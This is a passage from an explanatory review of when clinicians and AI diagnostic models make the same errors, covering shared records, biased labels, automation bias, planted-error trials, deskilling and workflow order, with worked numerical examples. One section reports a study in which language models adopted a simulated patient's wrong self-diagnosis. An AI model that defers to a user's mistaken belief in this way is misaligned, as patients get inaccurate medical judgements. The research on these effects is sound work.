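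| Cases | Share of all cases | Each is wrong | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 14% | 5.2% |

If their errors were unrelated across all cases, both would be wrong on about 2% (0.14 × 0.14). The actual figure is 5.2%, and the error correlation is 0.27. In general, the rate of shared errors exceeds the chance rate by the variance of the difficulty, here 0.032. The correlation of about 0.3 between physicians and older models on vignettes could therefore come entirely from a mix of easy and hard cases.

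The example assumes that the same cases are hard for the clinician and the AI. If a completely different fifth of the cases were hard for the AI, each would still be wrong on 14% of cases, but they would both be wrong on only 1.15%, which is less than expected by chance.

Kohli's nine language models erred on the same items far more often than the items' difficulty could explain.

Amoei and colleagues point out that a clinician and a model may misdiagnose an ambiguous case for different reasons, in which case their votes may not go to the same wrong answer.

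### Working from the same record

Even an easy case becomes hard if the notes leave out the crucial fact. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* (Hoxha, Savjani and colleagues, 2026), a language model, a medical physicist and a radiation oncologist each read the same 52 consultation notes and named the part of the body due for treatment. The researchers then checked the answers against the treatment that patients received.

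The model made eight errors, all partial, such as adding a site that doctors did not treat. On four of those eight notes, at least one of the human readers was wrong too. The human readers were wrong on only nine notes between them, so chance would have produced one or two overlaps. All three of the oncologist's errors were on notes that both the physicist and the model also got wrong. In one of these, all three listed the prostate because the note did, but a biopsy later found no active cancer there and the doctors left it out of the treatment. No reader could have known that from the note. The numbers are small and the task was simpler than diagnosis, but this case shows how relying on the same note can lead AI and clinicians to the same error.

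A record can also mislead because of how the patient tells the story. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turned 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam into conversations with a simulated patient. The patient described the illness neutrally in one version, but in the other was convinced of a particular wrong answer and stressed whatever seemed to support it, though the conversation still included the contrary facts. After three rounds, the AI chose one of four answers.

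GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% with the neutral patient to 73.8% with the patient convinced of a wrong diagnosis. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing. Across the six models, between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's diagnosis, compared with the one-third expected if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Telling the models to look out for the patient's bias made little consistent difference.

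The experiment also shows how one consultation can mislead a later reader. When the reasoning model o1-mini questioned the convinced patient itself, it was right 85.1% of the time, only about 2 percentage points less than with the neutral patient. When it judged from transcripts of GPT-4o's conversations instead, it was right 85.2% of the time for the neutral patient but only 72.8% for the convinced one. The transcripts included GPT-4o's replies as well as the patient's words, so both may have contributed to the drop. A doctor who gives a second opinion from a colleague's notes is in a similar position, since the colleague has already decided what to ask and what to write down.

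Zuo and colleagues tested no clinicians, and few real patients push a diagnosis that hard. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) compared ChatGPT with 265 Dutch medical residents by giving it the vignettes from five earlier experiments the residents had taken part in. Some vignettes contained true but distracting details. For example, a patient with stomach cancer smoked, took anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer, all of which suggest an ulcer.

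When such details came at the start of the vignette, the residents' accuracy fell from 54% to 39%, and GPT-4's fell from 58% to 25%. Both did slightly better when the details came at the end. Accuracy also fell, by about 10 percentage points for the residents and 13 to 17 for GPT-4, when the vignette described the patient as aggressive or distrustful, although this behaviour didn't point to any particular disease. The same sentence in the record therefore made errors more likely for both, which makes it a common cause of their errors. These results are averages, though, so they don't show that the residents and GPT-4 failed on the same vignettes.

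### Learning from clinicians' labels

An AI that reads scans learns from thousands of images labelled, for example, "fracture" or "normal". The labels often come from radiologists' reports. If a radiologist missed a fracture, the image enters the training set as "normal", and training penalises the AI for flagging the fracture.

The harm from missed diagnoses in an AI's training labels depends on the pattern of the misses. Suppose radiologists overlook 30% of all fractures roughly at random, perhaps because they are tired. A program that learns the labels perfectly will give any image of a fracture a 70% chance of carrying the label "fracture". If it flags every image above 50%, it will find all the fractures, including those the radiologists overlooked. Random mistakes in the labels therefore do little harm, and an AI can become more accurate than the people who labeled its training images.

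Suppose radiologists report 90% of obvious fractures but only 30% of hairline ones. A program trained on their reports will give a hairline fracture a 30% chance of being labeled a fracture. That is below its threshold for reporting a fracture, so it will miss every hairline fracture, while the radiologists miss 70%. Adding more images with labels from the same source would not correct this. A lower threshold could help, as could labels based on a more sensitive scan or on what later happened to the patient.

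Language models can inherit mistakes from text in a similar way. *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, by Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers asked four commercial models how to estimate kidney function and lung capacity. All four recommended formulas that adjust for race, an adjustment that evidence no longer supports. The old kidney formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which could make kidney disease look milder than it was. Such formulas were standard for years, so they are common in the medical literature that models learn from, and many practising doctors learned them too.

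This is good evidence that models can repeat outdated medical advice. It doesn't show how often a doctor and a model would apply the same formula to the same patient. It also concerns errors that come from once-accepted text, not errors where someone missed a finding.

### Biases with the same name

Psychologists have described many systematic errors in human judgement, and language models make errors that look much like them. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in NEJM AI in which Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier tested GPT-4 for ten of these biases. They wrote two versions of each scenario, with the same clinical facts but different wording or order. GPT-4 answered both versions 500 times, each time in the role of a different clinician.

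GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases. It recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of answers when the scenario gave the chance of survival, but in only 12% when it gave the equivalent chance of death. This gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier research on a similar scenario. GPT-4's answers also depended on the order of the information. It always listed pulmonary embolism as a possibility when coughing up blood came first, but did so only 26% of the time when the patient's chronic lung disease came first.

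The exception was base-rate neglect, the common human error of ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test. GPT-4 calculated the probability correctly more than 90% of the time, while clinicians do badly at this task. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro differed in other ways. It showed no framing effect in the surgery scenario, and some of its biases ran in the opposite direction to people's.

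The comparison of effect sizes is rough, because the 500 simulated clinicians were one model given different instructions and the physicians' figures came from other studies. A framing effect also shows only that someone's answers are inconsistent, not which one is wrong. Still, GPT-4 and a physician would both tend to lean against an operation if the referral letter described it by its death rate.

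In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 questions about the real notes of patients with breast, pancreatic or prostate cancer and had it explain its reasoning step by step. Reviewers found an error in 23.1% of its interpretations. Most errors (85.4%) were failures of reasoning, such as relying on one detail, and relatively few came from misreading the question or inventing facts. Reviewers most often labelled the errors as confirmation bias or anchoring. These two biases were also overrepresented among the recommendations that reviewers rated as potentially harmful.

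The reviewers used those labels loosely. In psychology, confirmation bias means favoring evidence that supports what one already believes, but the reviewers applied the term when GPT-4 didn't check whether a piece of information was appropriate for its answer. That omission may have nothing to do with a prior belief. The study also had no clinicians answer the same questions, so it can't show whether they would have made the same errors.

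Amoei and colleagues make the general point that giving a clinician's error and a model's error the same name does not prove that they occur on the same cases. Anchoring in a clinician means fixating on a first impression, which might come from the patient's appearance or a nurse's remark. In a model, it plausibly comes from the content and order of the prompt. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) traces models' apparent biases to statistical patterns in their training data rather than to human psychology. Suppose a clinician and an AI each anchor wrongly on 100 of 1,000 cases. If their triggers are unrelated, they will both anchor wrongly on about 10 of the same cases, but if the same opening sentence always triggers the error in both, they will share all 100. A study that only counts how often each one anchors wrongly would report 10% for both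 in either situation.

Some cues probably mislead both AI and clinicians. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated two of a patient's medicines as a sign of HIV and diagnosed Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. The patient did not have HIV. Doctors had prescribed the medicines to prevent infection after a transplant for lymphoma, and the lymphoma had returned. A hurried doctor might well read that medication list the same way.

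It is unclear how far newer models avoid these errors. The reasoning model o1-mini mostly withstood the convinced patient. But *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared two openly available models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning gave no protection. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested reasoning models from three companies on ten scenarios. One model avoided six of the ten biases, although its answers were inflexible. The models' answers differed significantly from those of 2,507 physicians in every scenario, which is a further reason not to assume that AI and physicians make the same mistakes.

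### Errors that the reference standard hides

All of these causes can also affect the experts who decide which answer counts as correct. If they read the same record and make the same mistake as the clinician and the AI, the study will score the mistake as correct.

Suppose a clinician and an AI diagnose the same 1,000 cases, and a study scores them against a panel's diagnoses. Each is wrong on 100 cases, and on 50 of those they give the same wrong answer. The panel makes the same mistake on 40 of those 50, so the study counts both as right. The panel also repeats the clinician's mistake on 20 of the cases that only the clinician got wrong, so the study counts the clinician as right and the AI as wrong on those.

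| | Both right | Only clinician wrong | Only AI wrong | Both wrong | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True result | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.44 |
| Scored by the panel | 890 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 0.13 |

Four fifths of the shared errors are missing from these figures, so the two diagnosticians' errors look almost independent. The AI also appears to make twice as many errors as the clinician (80 against 40), though they are equally accurate. A hospital that relied on these figures would overestimate how well the two can check each other, and might reject the AI for being right when the panel was wrong.

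Hoxha and colleagues scored their model both ways. It got 94.2% against human readers' answers and 92.3% against the treatment given. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only one note out of 52 and could easily be chance. The prostate case shows the mechanism better, because both human readers had also listed the prostate and would have marked the model's answer as correct.

A reference standard can also err in the opposite direction, making AI and clinicians appear to share errors they didn't make, as may have happened in Nkansah and colleagues' study. When available, a biopsy or the later course of the illness avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how anyone read the original record.

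### Why many errors still differ

Fatigue affects clinicians but not models. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. Models have weaknesses of their own. They generate fabricated content, produce answers that build on unsafe premises in a question, and give different answers to the same question on different runs. Their accuracy also changes when the same clinical facts appear in a different order.

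Recent experience can also mislead clinicians. In two of the experiments that Schmidt and colleagues reused, residents first considered a disease and then diagnosed patients who resembled it but had something else. Their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. ChatGPT went through the same sequence, and its accuracy didn't change, even when the researchers told it to keep the earlier cases in mind. So misleading details in the record affected both the residents and ChatGPT, but recent experience affected only the residents.

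Two readers can also weigh the same record differently. In *Integrating a host biomarker with a large language model for diagnosis*, GPT-4 and three physicians used the same information to judge whether patients had a lung infection. For nine patients, GPT-4 diagnosed an infection more often than the physicians did. In six of these cases, the chest X-ray report raised the possibility of infection but the clinical notes did not mention it, which suggests that GPT-4 gave more weight to the X-ray report.

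Differences of this kind lower the error correlation, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of shared errors. In the example with easy and hard cases, suppose the clinician also makes a careless mistake on a random 5% of cases. The correlation falls from 0.27 to 0.23, but the share of cases that both get wrong rises from 5.2% to 5.6%. The AI is now more useful to this clinician because it can catch many of the careless mistakes, but the hard cases are as dangerous as before.

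### Whether the two sets of errors add up

*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, JAMA Internal Medicine, late 2026) takes a more pessimistic view, arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate instead of cancelling out.

If a clinician and a chatbot make many of the same mistakes, checking each other's work helps much less than it would if their errors were unrelated. However, relying on unchecked work also does less damage. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of cases and both are wrong on 5%. If the clinician builds on the chatbot's work without checking it, for example by reasoning from its summary of the notes, a mistake by either one can spoil the diagnosis, and up to 15% of cases will go wrong. If each reliably catches the other's mistakes, only the 5% they share will remain. With unrelated errors, the figures would be up to 19% and 1%.

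The article's argument is strongest for the first arrangement and for shared mistakes, where the chatbot's agreement falsely reassures the clinician. But it is overstated as a general rule. In the three randomised trials that compared physicians with and without an AI, those with access scored higher, which would be surprising if the AI had simply added its errors to theirs.

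## How seeing the AI's answer changes the clinician's errors

When a clinician sees the AI's answer before deciding, the two can also share errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, traces the idea to aviation research. *Black Box Warning* quotes an early explanation by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

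Clinicians were already accepting computers' mistakes before modern AI. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases ended in unnecessary drug treatment.

### How advice creates shared errors

Suppose an AI and a clinician separately answer yes or no on 1,000 cases. The AI is wrong on 100 and the clinician on 200, and their errors are unrelated, so both are wrong on 20. Only the AI is right on 180 cases, and only the clinician is right on 80.

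Suppose the clinician sees the AI's answer before deciding, and adopts it in half of the 180 cases where only the AI would have been right and in 40% of the 80 where only the clinician would have been right. This corrects 90 errors and creates 32 new ones.

| | Both right | Only clinician wrong | Only AI wrong | Both wrong | Clinician's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 | 200 |
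| Clinician sees the AI's answer | 810 | 90 | 48 | 52 | 142 |

The clinician's errors fall from 200 to 142, which benefits patients. But the number of errors the clinician shares with the AI rises from 20 to 52, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.36.

Part of that rise in correlation is harmless. If the clinician adopted half of the AI's correct answers and none of its wrong ones, there would still be 20 shared errors, but the correlation would rise to 0.10 because the clinician would make fewer errors overall and the shared ones would be a larger fraction of them. The number of shared errors is therefore a better measure of the damage than the correlation.

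Shared errors are dangerous because they don't show up as disagreements. When the clinician and the AI answer separately, they agree on 740 cases and are wrong on 2.7% of those, or 20 cases. When the clinician has seen the AI's answers, they agree on 862 cases and are wrong on 6.0%, or 52 cases. These errors would remain even if a third person reviewed every disagreement and always settled it correctly.

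The clinician's own record would not reveal the problem either. A clinician who adopted half of the AI's useful corrections and all of its mistakes would make 190 errors, still fewer than 200, but would catch none of the AI's 100 errors.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers often test how frequently people follow wrong advice by deliberately giving them some. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

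Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. At those rates, two inexperienced radiologists reading separately would both be wrong on about 64% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions (0.802 × 0.802). A second reader who has seen the same suggestion is therefore a poor safeguard against it.

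In a larger 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians in 13 American states on cases of acute respiratory failure. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided baseline. Showing clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had used recovered little of the loss.

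Training in the use of AI might help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. Half of the physicians could see unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

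One vignette described a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood test showed antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals between nerves and muscles. Bihorac recounts that the altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

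Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors. That group received flawed advice on only half of its vignettes, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap in top-diagnosis accuracy on the affected vignettes was about 29 points. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

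The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. Some of the gap between the groups therefore comes from the help that good advice gave, and we can't tell how many physicians gave up a correct diagnosis of their own. Jabbour and colleagues' comparison with an unaided baseline is better evidence that bad advice does harm. Because everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, we also can't tell how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

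Comparisons that use an AI's natural errors have a different weakness, because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but some of that gap would probably have existed without the aid. Planting errors in randomly chosen cases avoids this problem.

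### Persuasive explanations

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's explanations make its mistakes easier to spot, using 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong, for an average gain of about 3.3 points. But the students' errors also became more like the AI's, because they made fewer errors where the AI was right and more where it was wrong.

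Khanna and colleagues attribute this to explanations that are equally persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong. Experience may offer some protection. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, practising physicians in another study stayed accurate when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. The protection was only partial in the mammogram experiment, where even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion.

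In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. This could make the results look worse than everyday practice, where clinicians would have fewer AI errors to copy. But the results could also look better than everyday practice, because people monitor highly reliable systems poorly, as the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns. A clinician who has seen a thousand correct answers may be less likely to catch the next wrong one than a participant who has just seen several obvious mistakes.

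### When outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians might learn to distrust a faulty AI by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each saw 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but in fact the drug worked equally well in both groups. The doctors chose whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

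In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The doctors treated 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for patients labelled "high" and 51 for those labelled "low". The correct rating was 50 for both groups.

The doctors' treatment choices made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients and about 48% of the "low" patients would recover, only because more of the "high" patients got a drug that worked. A doctor who looked only at recoveries in each group would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and few of the "high" patients were untreated.

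This explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, in which the drug was useless and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated the drug at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero. They would have seen about 16 "high" patients recover after treatment but only 8 "low" ones, and may have judged the drug by these recoveries without considering how many patients recovered without it.

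Neither experiment involved making a diagnosis, and both removed almost everything a doctor would normally use to question a label. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable when the disease was unfamiliar and nothing suggested that the system was experimental. There was also no comparison group without labels. Still, the doctors rated the drug after seeing 60 outcomes that contradicted the labels, so experience alone does not reliably correct misplaced trust.

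### Clinicians who ignore good advice

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Participants in the AI group first diagnosed each case alone, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. Their top-3 accuracy rose from 25.4% to 57.5%, while the group without AI scored 37.2%.

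In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these (48%). Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 appears to include answers where GPT-5 was also right. If so, participants adopted wrong advice at a higher rate than 1 in 69. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so the main loss in this trial came from participants rejecting correct suggestions.

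Radiologists have also given AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team with 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them at reading chest X-rays on one standard measure, but access to it did not improve their accuracy on average.

The table shows how much these differences matter in the worked example by applying switching rates from two sources to the same 1,000 cases. The second row uses rates from the ten datasets on AI advice that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

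| Source of the rates | Adopts the AI's answer when only the AI is right | Adopts it when only the clinician is right | Clinician's errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50% | 40% | 142 | 52 |
| Berger and colleagues | 34% | 20% | 155 | 36 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 48% | 1% | 115 | 21 |

The kidney specialists' rates would add almost no shared errors, while the rates from the ten datasets would nearly double them. The clinician is more accurate than before under all three sets of rates, but still catches more of the AI's mistakes under some than under others.

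AI can greatly reduce clinicians' errors while still spoiling a few of their correct answers. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians used reports to classify deposits in the arteries of the neck. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, junior physicians cut their most common error from 88 readings to 21. But they also got 33 of 800 readings (4.1%) wrong that they had got right without it. Most of these cases were borderline or had ambiguously worded reports.

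Evidence from real consultations is scarce. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the appointment. A classification program could barely distinguish their notes from those of other physicians, so wholesale copying is unlikely. However, this comparison would not detect a physician who adopted the chatbot's diagnosis in a few percent of cases and wrote it up in the usual style.

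### Whether assisted clinicians beat the better partner

Advice from an AI can make a clinician more accurate without producing complementarity, because the AI alone may be more accurate still. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. Only two could be combined to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy. In those two, clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is practically useless.

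Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together gave a clearer result, with assisted clinicians scoring 4.88 percentage points higher than unassisted ones (0.65 to 9.12). But Wang and colleagues predict that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The meta-analysis reports only that assisted clinicians did not always outperform the AI alone, so it can't establish whether the combination generally beats the better of clinician and AI alone.

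In September 2026, several outlets reported that software certified for diagnosis had not made doctors more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) and MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) both describe ALLIANCE, a trial that Kremer, Knitza and colleagues had posted as a preprint. It tested Prof. Valmed, a language model with European approval for medical use, with 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway. About a quarter of them specialized in rheumatology, the treatment of joint and autoimmune diseases. Each physician diagnosed three published cases of rare conditions, first unaided and then with either the software or conventional resources.

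| | Unaided top-1 accuracy | Aided top-1 accuracy | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Conventional resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

The software helped physicians by about 11 points, but no more than looking things up in the usual way. The trial's registration record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, specified that comparison in advance. The headlines are accurate only if "did not improve" means "compared with other tools". The time saved is also a benefit.

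Prof. Valmed's first diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time when it worked alone, the same as the assisted physicians' score. Physicians would have got this score by copying the software's answers, but they could also have got it by making some good changes and some bad ones. MedPage Today reports that the researchers found substantial over-reliance in an exploratory analysis. Average confidence in the software group rose from 39% to 57%, so it exceeded accuracy by even more than before. The study used only three cases, so a different choice of diseases could easily have changed the result.

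A trial by some of the same researchers had a better outcome. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model outperformed both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also took much longer than the other students (505 seconds against 287), whereas the physicians in ALLIANCE used the software to finish sooner. The students may have improved on the model because they spent the extra time checking, although the two trials also differed in their participants and software.

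### Lung scans and less similar errors

The strongest evidence against the idea that clinicians simply grow more dependent on AI comes from two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to tell malignant from harmless nodules on lung scans. The novices heard a lecture, attended a workshop on ten cases and then classified 30 scans. The AI was right on 25 of the 30. It outlined the nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed features such as size and density.

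The first experiment assigned 336 novices to four conditions, with 84 in each. One condition provided the AI's help during the workshop, one during the 30 scans, one during both and one during neither. He and colleagues then calculated how every possible group of three novices within each condition would have done by majority vote.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent | Common-error index |
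|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 47.1 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 41.3 |
| Scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 25.7 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 21.2 |

The common-error index measures how alike people's mistakes are. For each scan that a novice got wrong, the researchers counted how many others in the same condition also got it wrong, and averaged these counts. Without AI, an average of 47 of the 83 other novices had made the same mistake. With AI during the scans, the average was 26.

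The index falls automatically when people make fewer errors, but that explains only part of the change. If each group's errors had been spread evenly over the scans, the index would have been about 27 without AI and 20 with it, so the excess over that level shrank from about 20 to 5. The votes confirm that errors overlapped less with AI. Because of overlapping errors, groups without AI scored 5.1 percentage points below independent voters, while groups with AI during the scans scored only 2.3 points below. When groups had AI help only during the workshop, the index was slightly lower than without AI, but the shortfall was larger, at 6.4 points.

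These novices had heard the same lecture and started out with the same bad habits, so showing them all the same AI could make their errors less alike. Groups of three called 41.5% of the harmless nodules malignant without AI, and 13.2% with AI during the scans. If ten novices all mistake the same scar for cancer and seven of them accept the AI's correct suggestion, that shared error mostly disappears, and the remaining errors are more scattered. However, missed cancers rose from 17.5% to 21.6% for groups of three.

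The index also compares novices only with each other, so it doesn't measure whether they shared the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, novices who had it only during the scans followed it 33% of the time. When it was right, they were wrong 23% of the time, so they were still slightly more likely to err when the AI did. He and colleagues do not report how often unassisted novices erred on the five cases the AI got wrong, so we can't tell whether its help increased that overlap.

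Seeing the AI's answers can reduce the errors clinicians share with each other while increasing the errors they share with the AI. Suppose two clinicians like the one in the worked example, whose errors are unrelated, see the same AI's answers and decide separately. Without the AI's answers, both clinicians are wrong on 40 of 1,000 cases, and the AI is also wrong on 4 of those. With them, both clinicians are wrong on only 36 cases, but the AI is also wrong on 27 of those. Counting only the errors the two clinicians share would show a small improvement and miss the almost sevenfold increase in cases that all three get wrong.

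The experiments also differed from the planted-error trials in ways that favored the AI. Its errors were real rather than planted, it was right five times out of six, and the researchers told the novices that it could be wrong. Cash prizes for the best performers gave them a reason to check its answers. As beginners, they also had more to gain from good advice than specialists do, and fewer correct answers to give up. The two kinds of trial are therefore compatible, since an AI can reduce the mistakes people share when it is right and still create new ones when it is wrong.

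### Loss of unaided skill

Regular use of an AI may also make clinicians worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspicious tissue on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using it in some procedures. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards.

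A likely explanation is that doctors who are used to the software's marks search less carefully when there are none. But the study was observational and compared different patients before and after, so differences in their health or a change in the doctors' workload could have contributed to the fall. According to He et al., another observational study, by Sundaresan and Guler, linked the adoption of software that recommends treatments to slower learning from experience.

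Experiments with learners have had more favorable results. In He and colleagues' second study, with 240 new participants, one group had the AI for the first 15 scans but not the next 15. They were right on 87.7% of the later scans, compared with 77.8% for novices who had never had the AI. Their common-error index was also lower, at 18.4 compared with 31.9. This shows that novices can learn from an AI, at least for the length of one session. It is only weak evidence about how using an AI for months affects doctors who already have the skill.

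Whether the AI gives answers or asks questions also matters. Bihorac describes a 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues with fourth-year medical students in China. One AI gave answers on request, and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access, 24.6% of students who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers and 9% of those who had worked without any AI. Students who could get answers therefore did no worse than those without AI. The result rests on a single test case, and the analysis left out about a fifth of the students.

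People can also keep making an AI's particular mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute showed this in 2023 in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using simulated tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. Their simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on one mixture. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports a similar later experiment. On the mixture that the AI got wrong, people without its help erred 4% of the time and people with it 35%. In a second phase, when neither group had the AI, they erred 6% and 24% of the time. Among people who had been told that the AI could err, the second-phase rate was 15%. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a test of warning signals with physicians.

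Because of these lasting effects, a clinician's judgement may not be fully separate from the AI's. A hospital can hide the AI's answer until the clinician has decided, which prevents copying on that case. But a clinician who has used the same system for months may have lost some of the skill needed to catch its errors, or may have learned to make them too.

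## Workflows that keep the judgements separate

The answers in the simulated pools were separate by design, but a clinic has to arrange that separation itself. It must decide who answers first, what each party sees beforehand, how to combine the answers and who settles a disagreement. The separation can fail on the AI's side as well as the clinician's.

### Who answers first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two possible orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The vignettes came from a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, in which access to an ordinary chatbot barely helped.

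In one arm, 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI, saw its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The AI also produced a table that listed each diagnosis with a short critique and showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it. Physicians saw this table automatically when the AI answered second and could ask for it when the AI answered first.

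Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, AI answering second | 82% |
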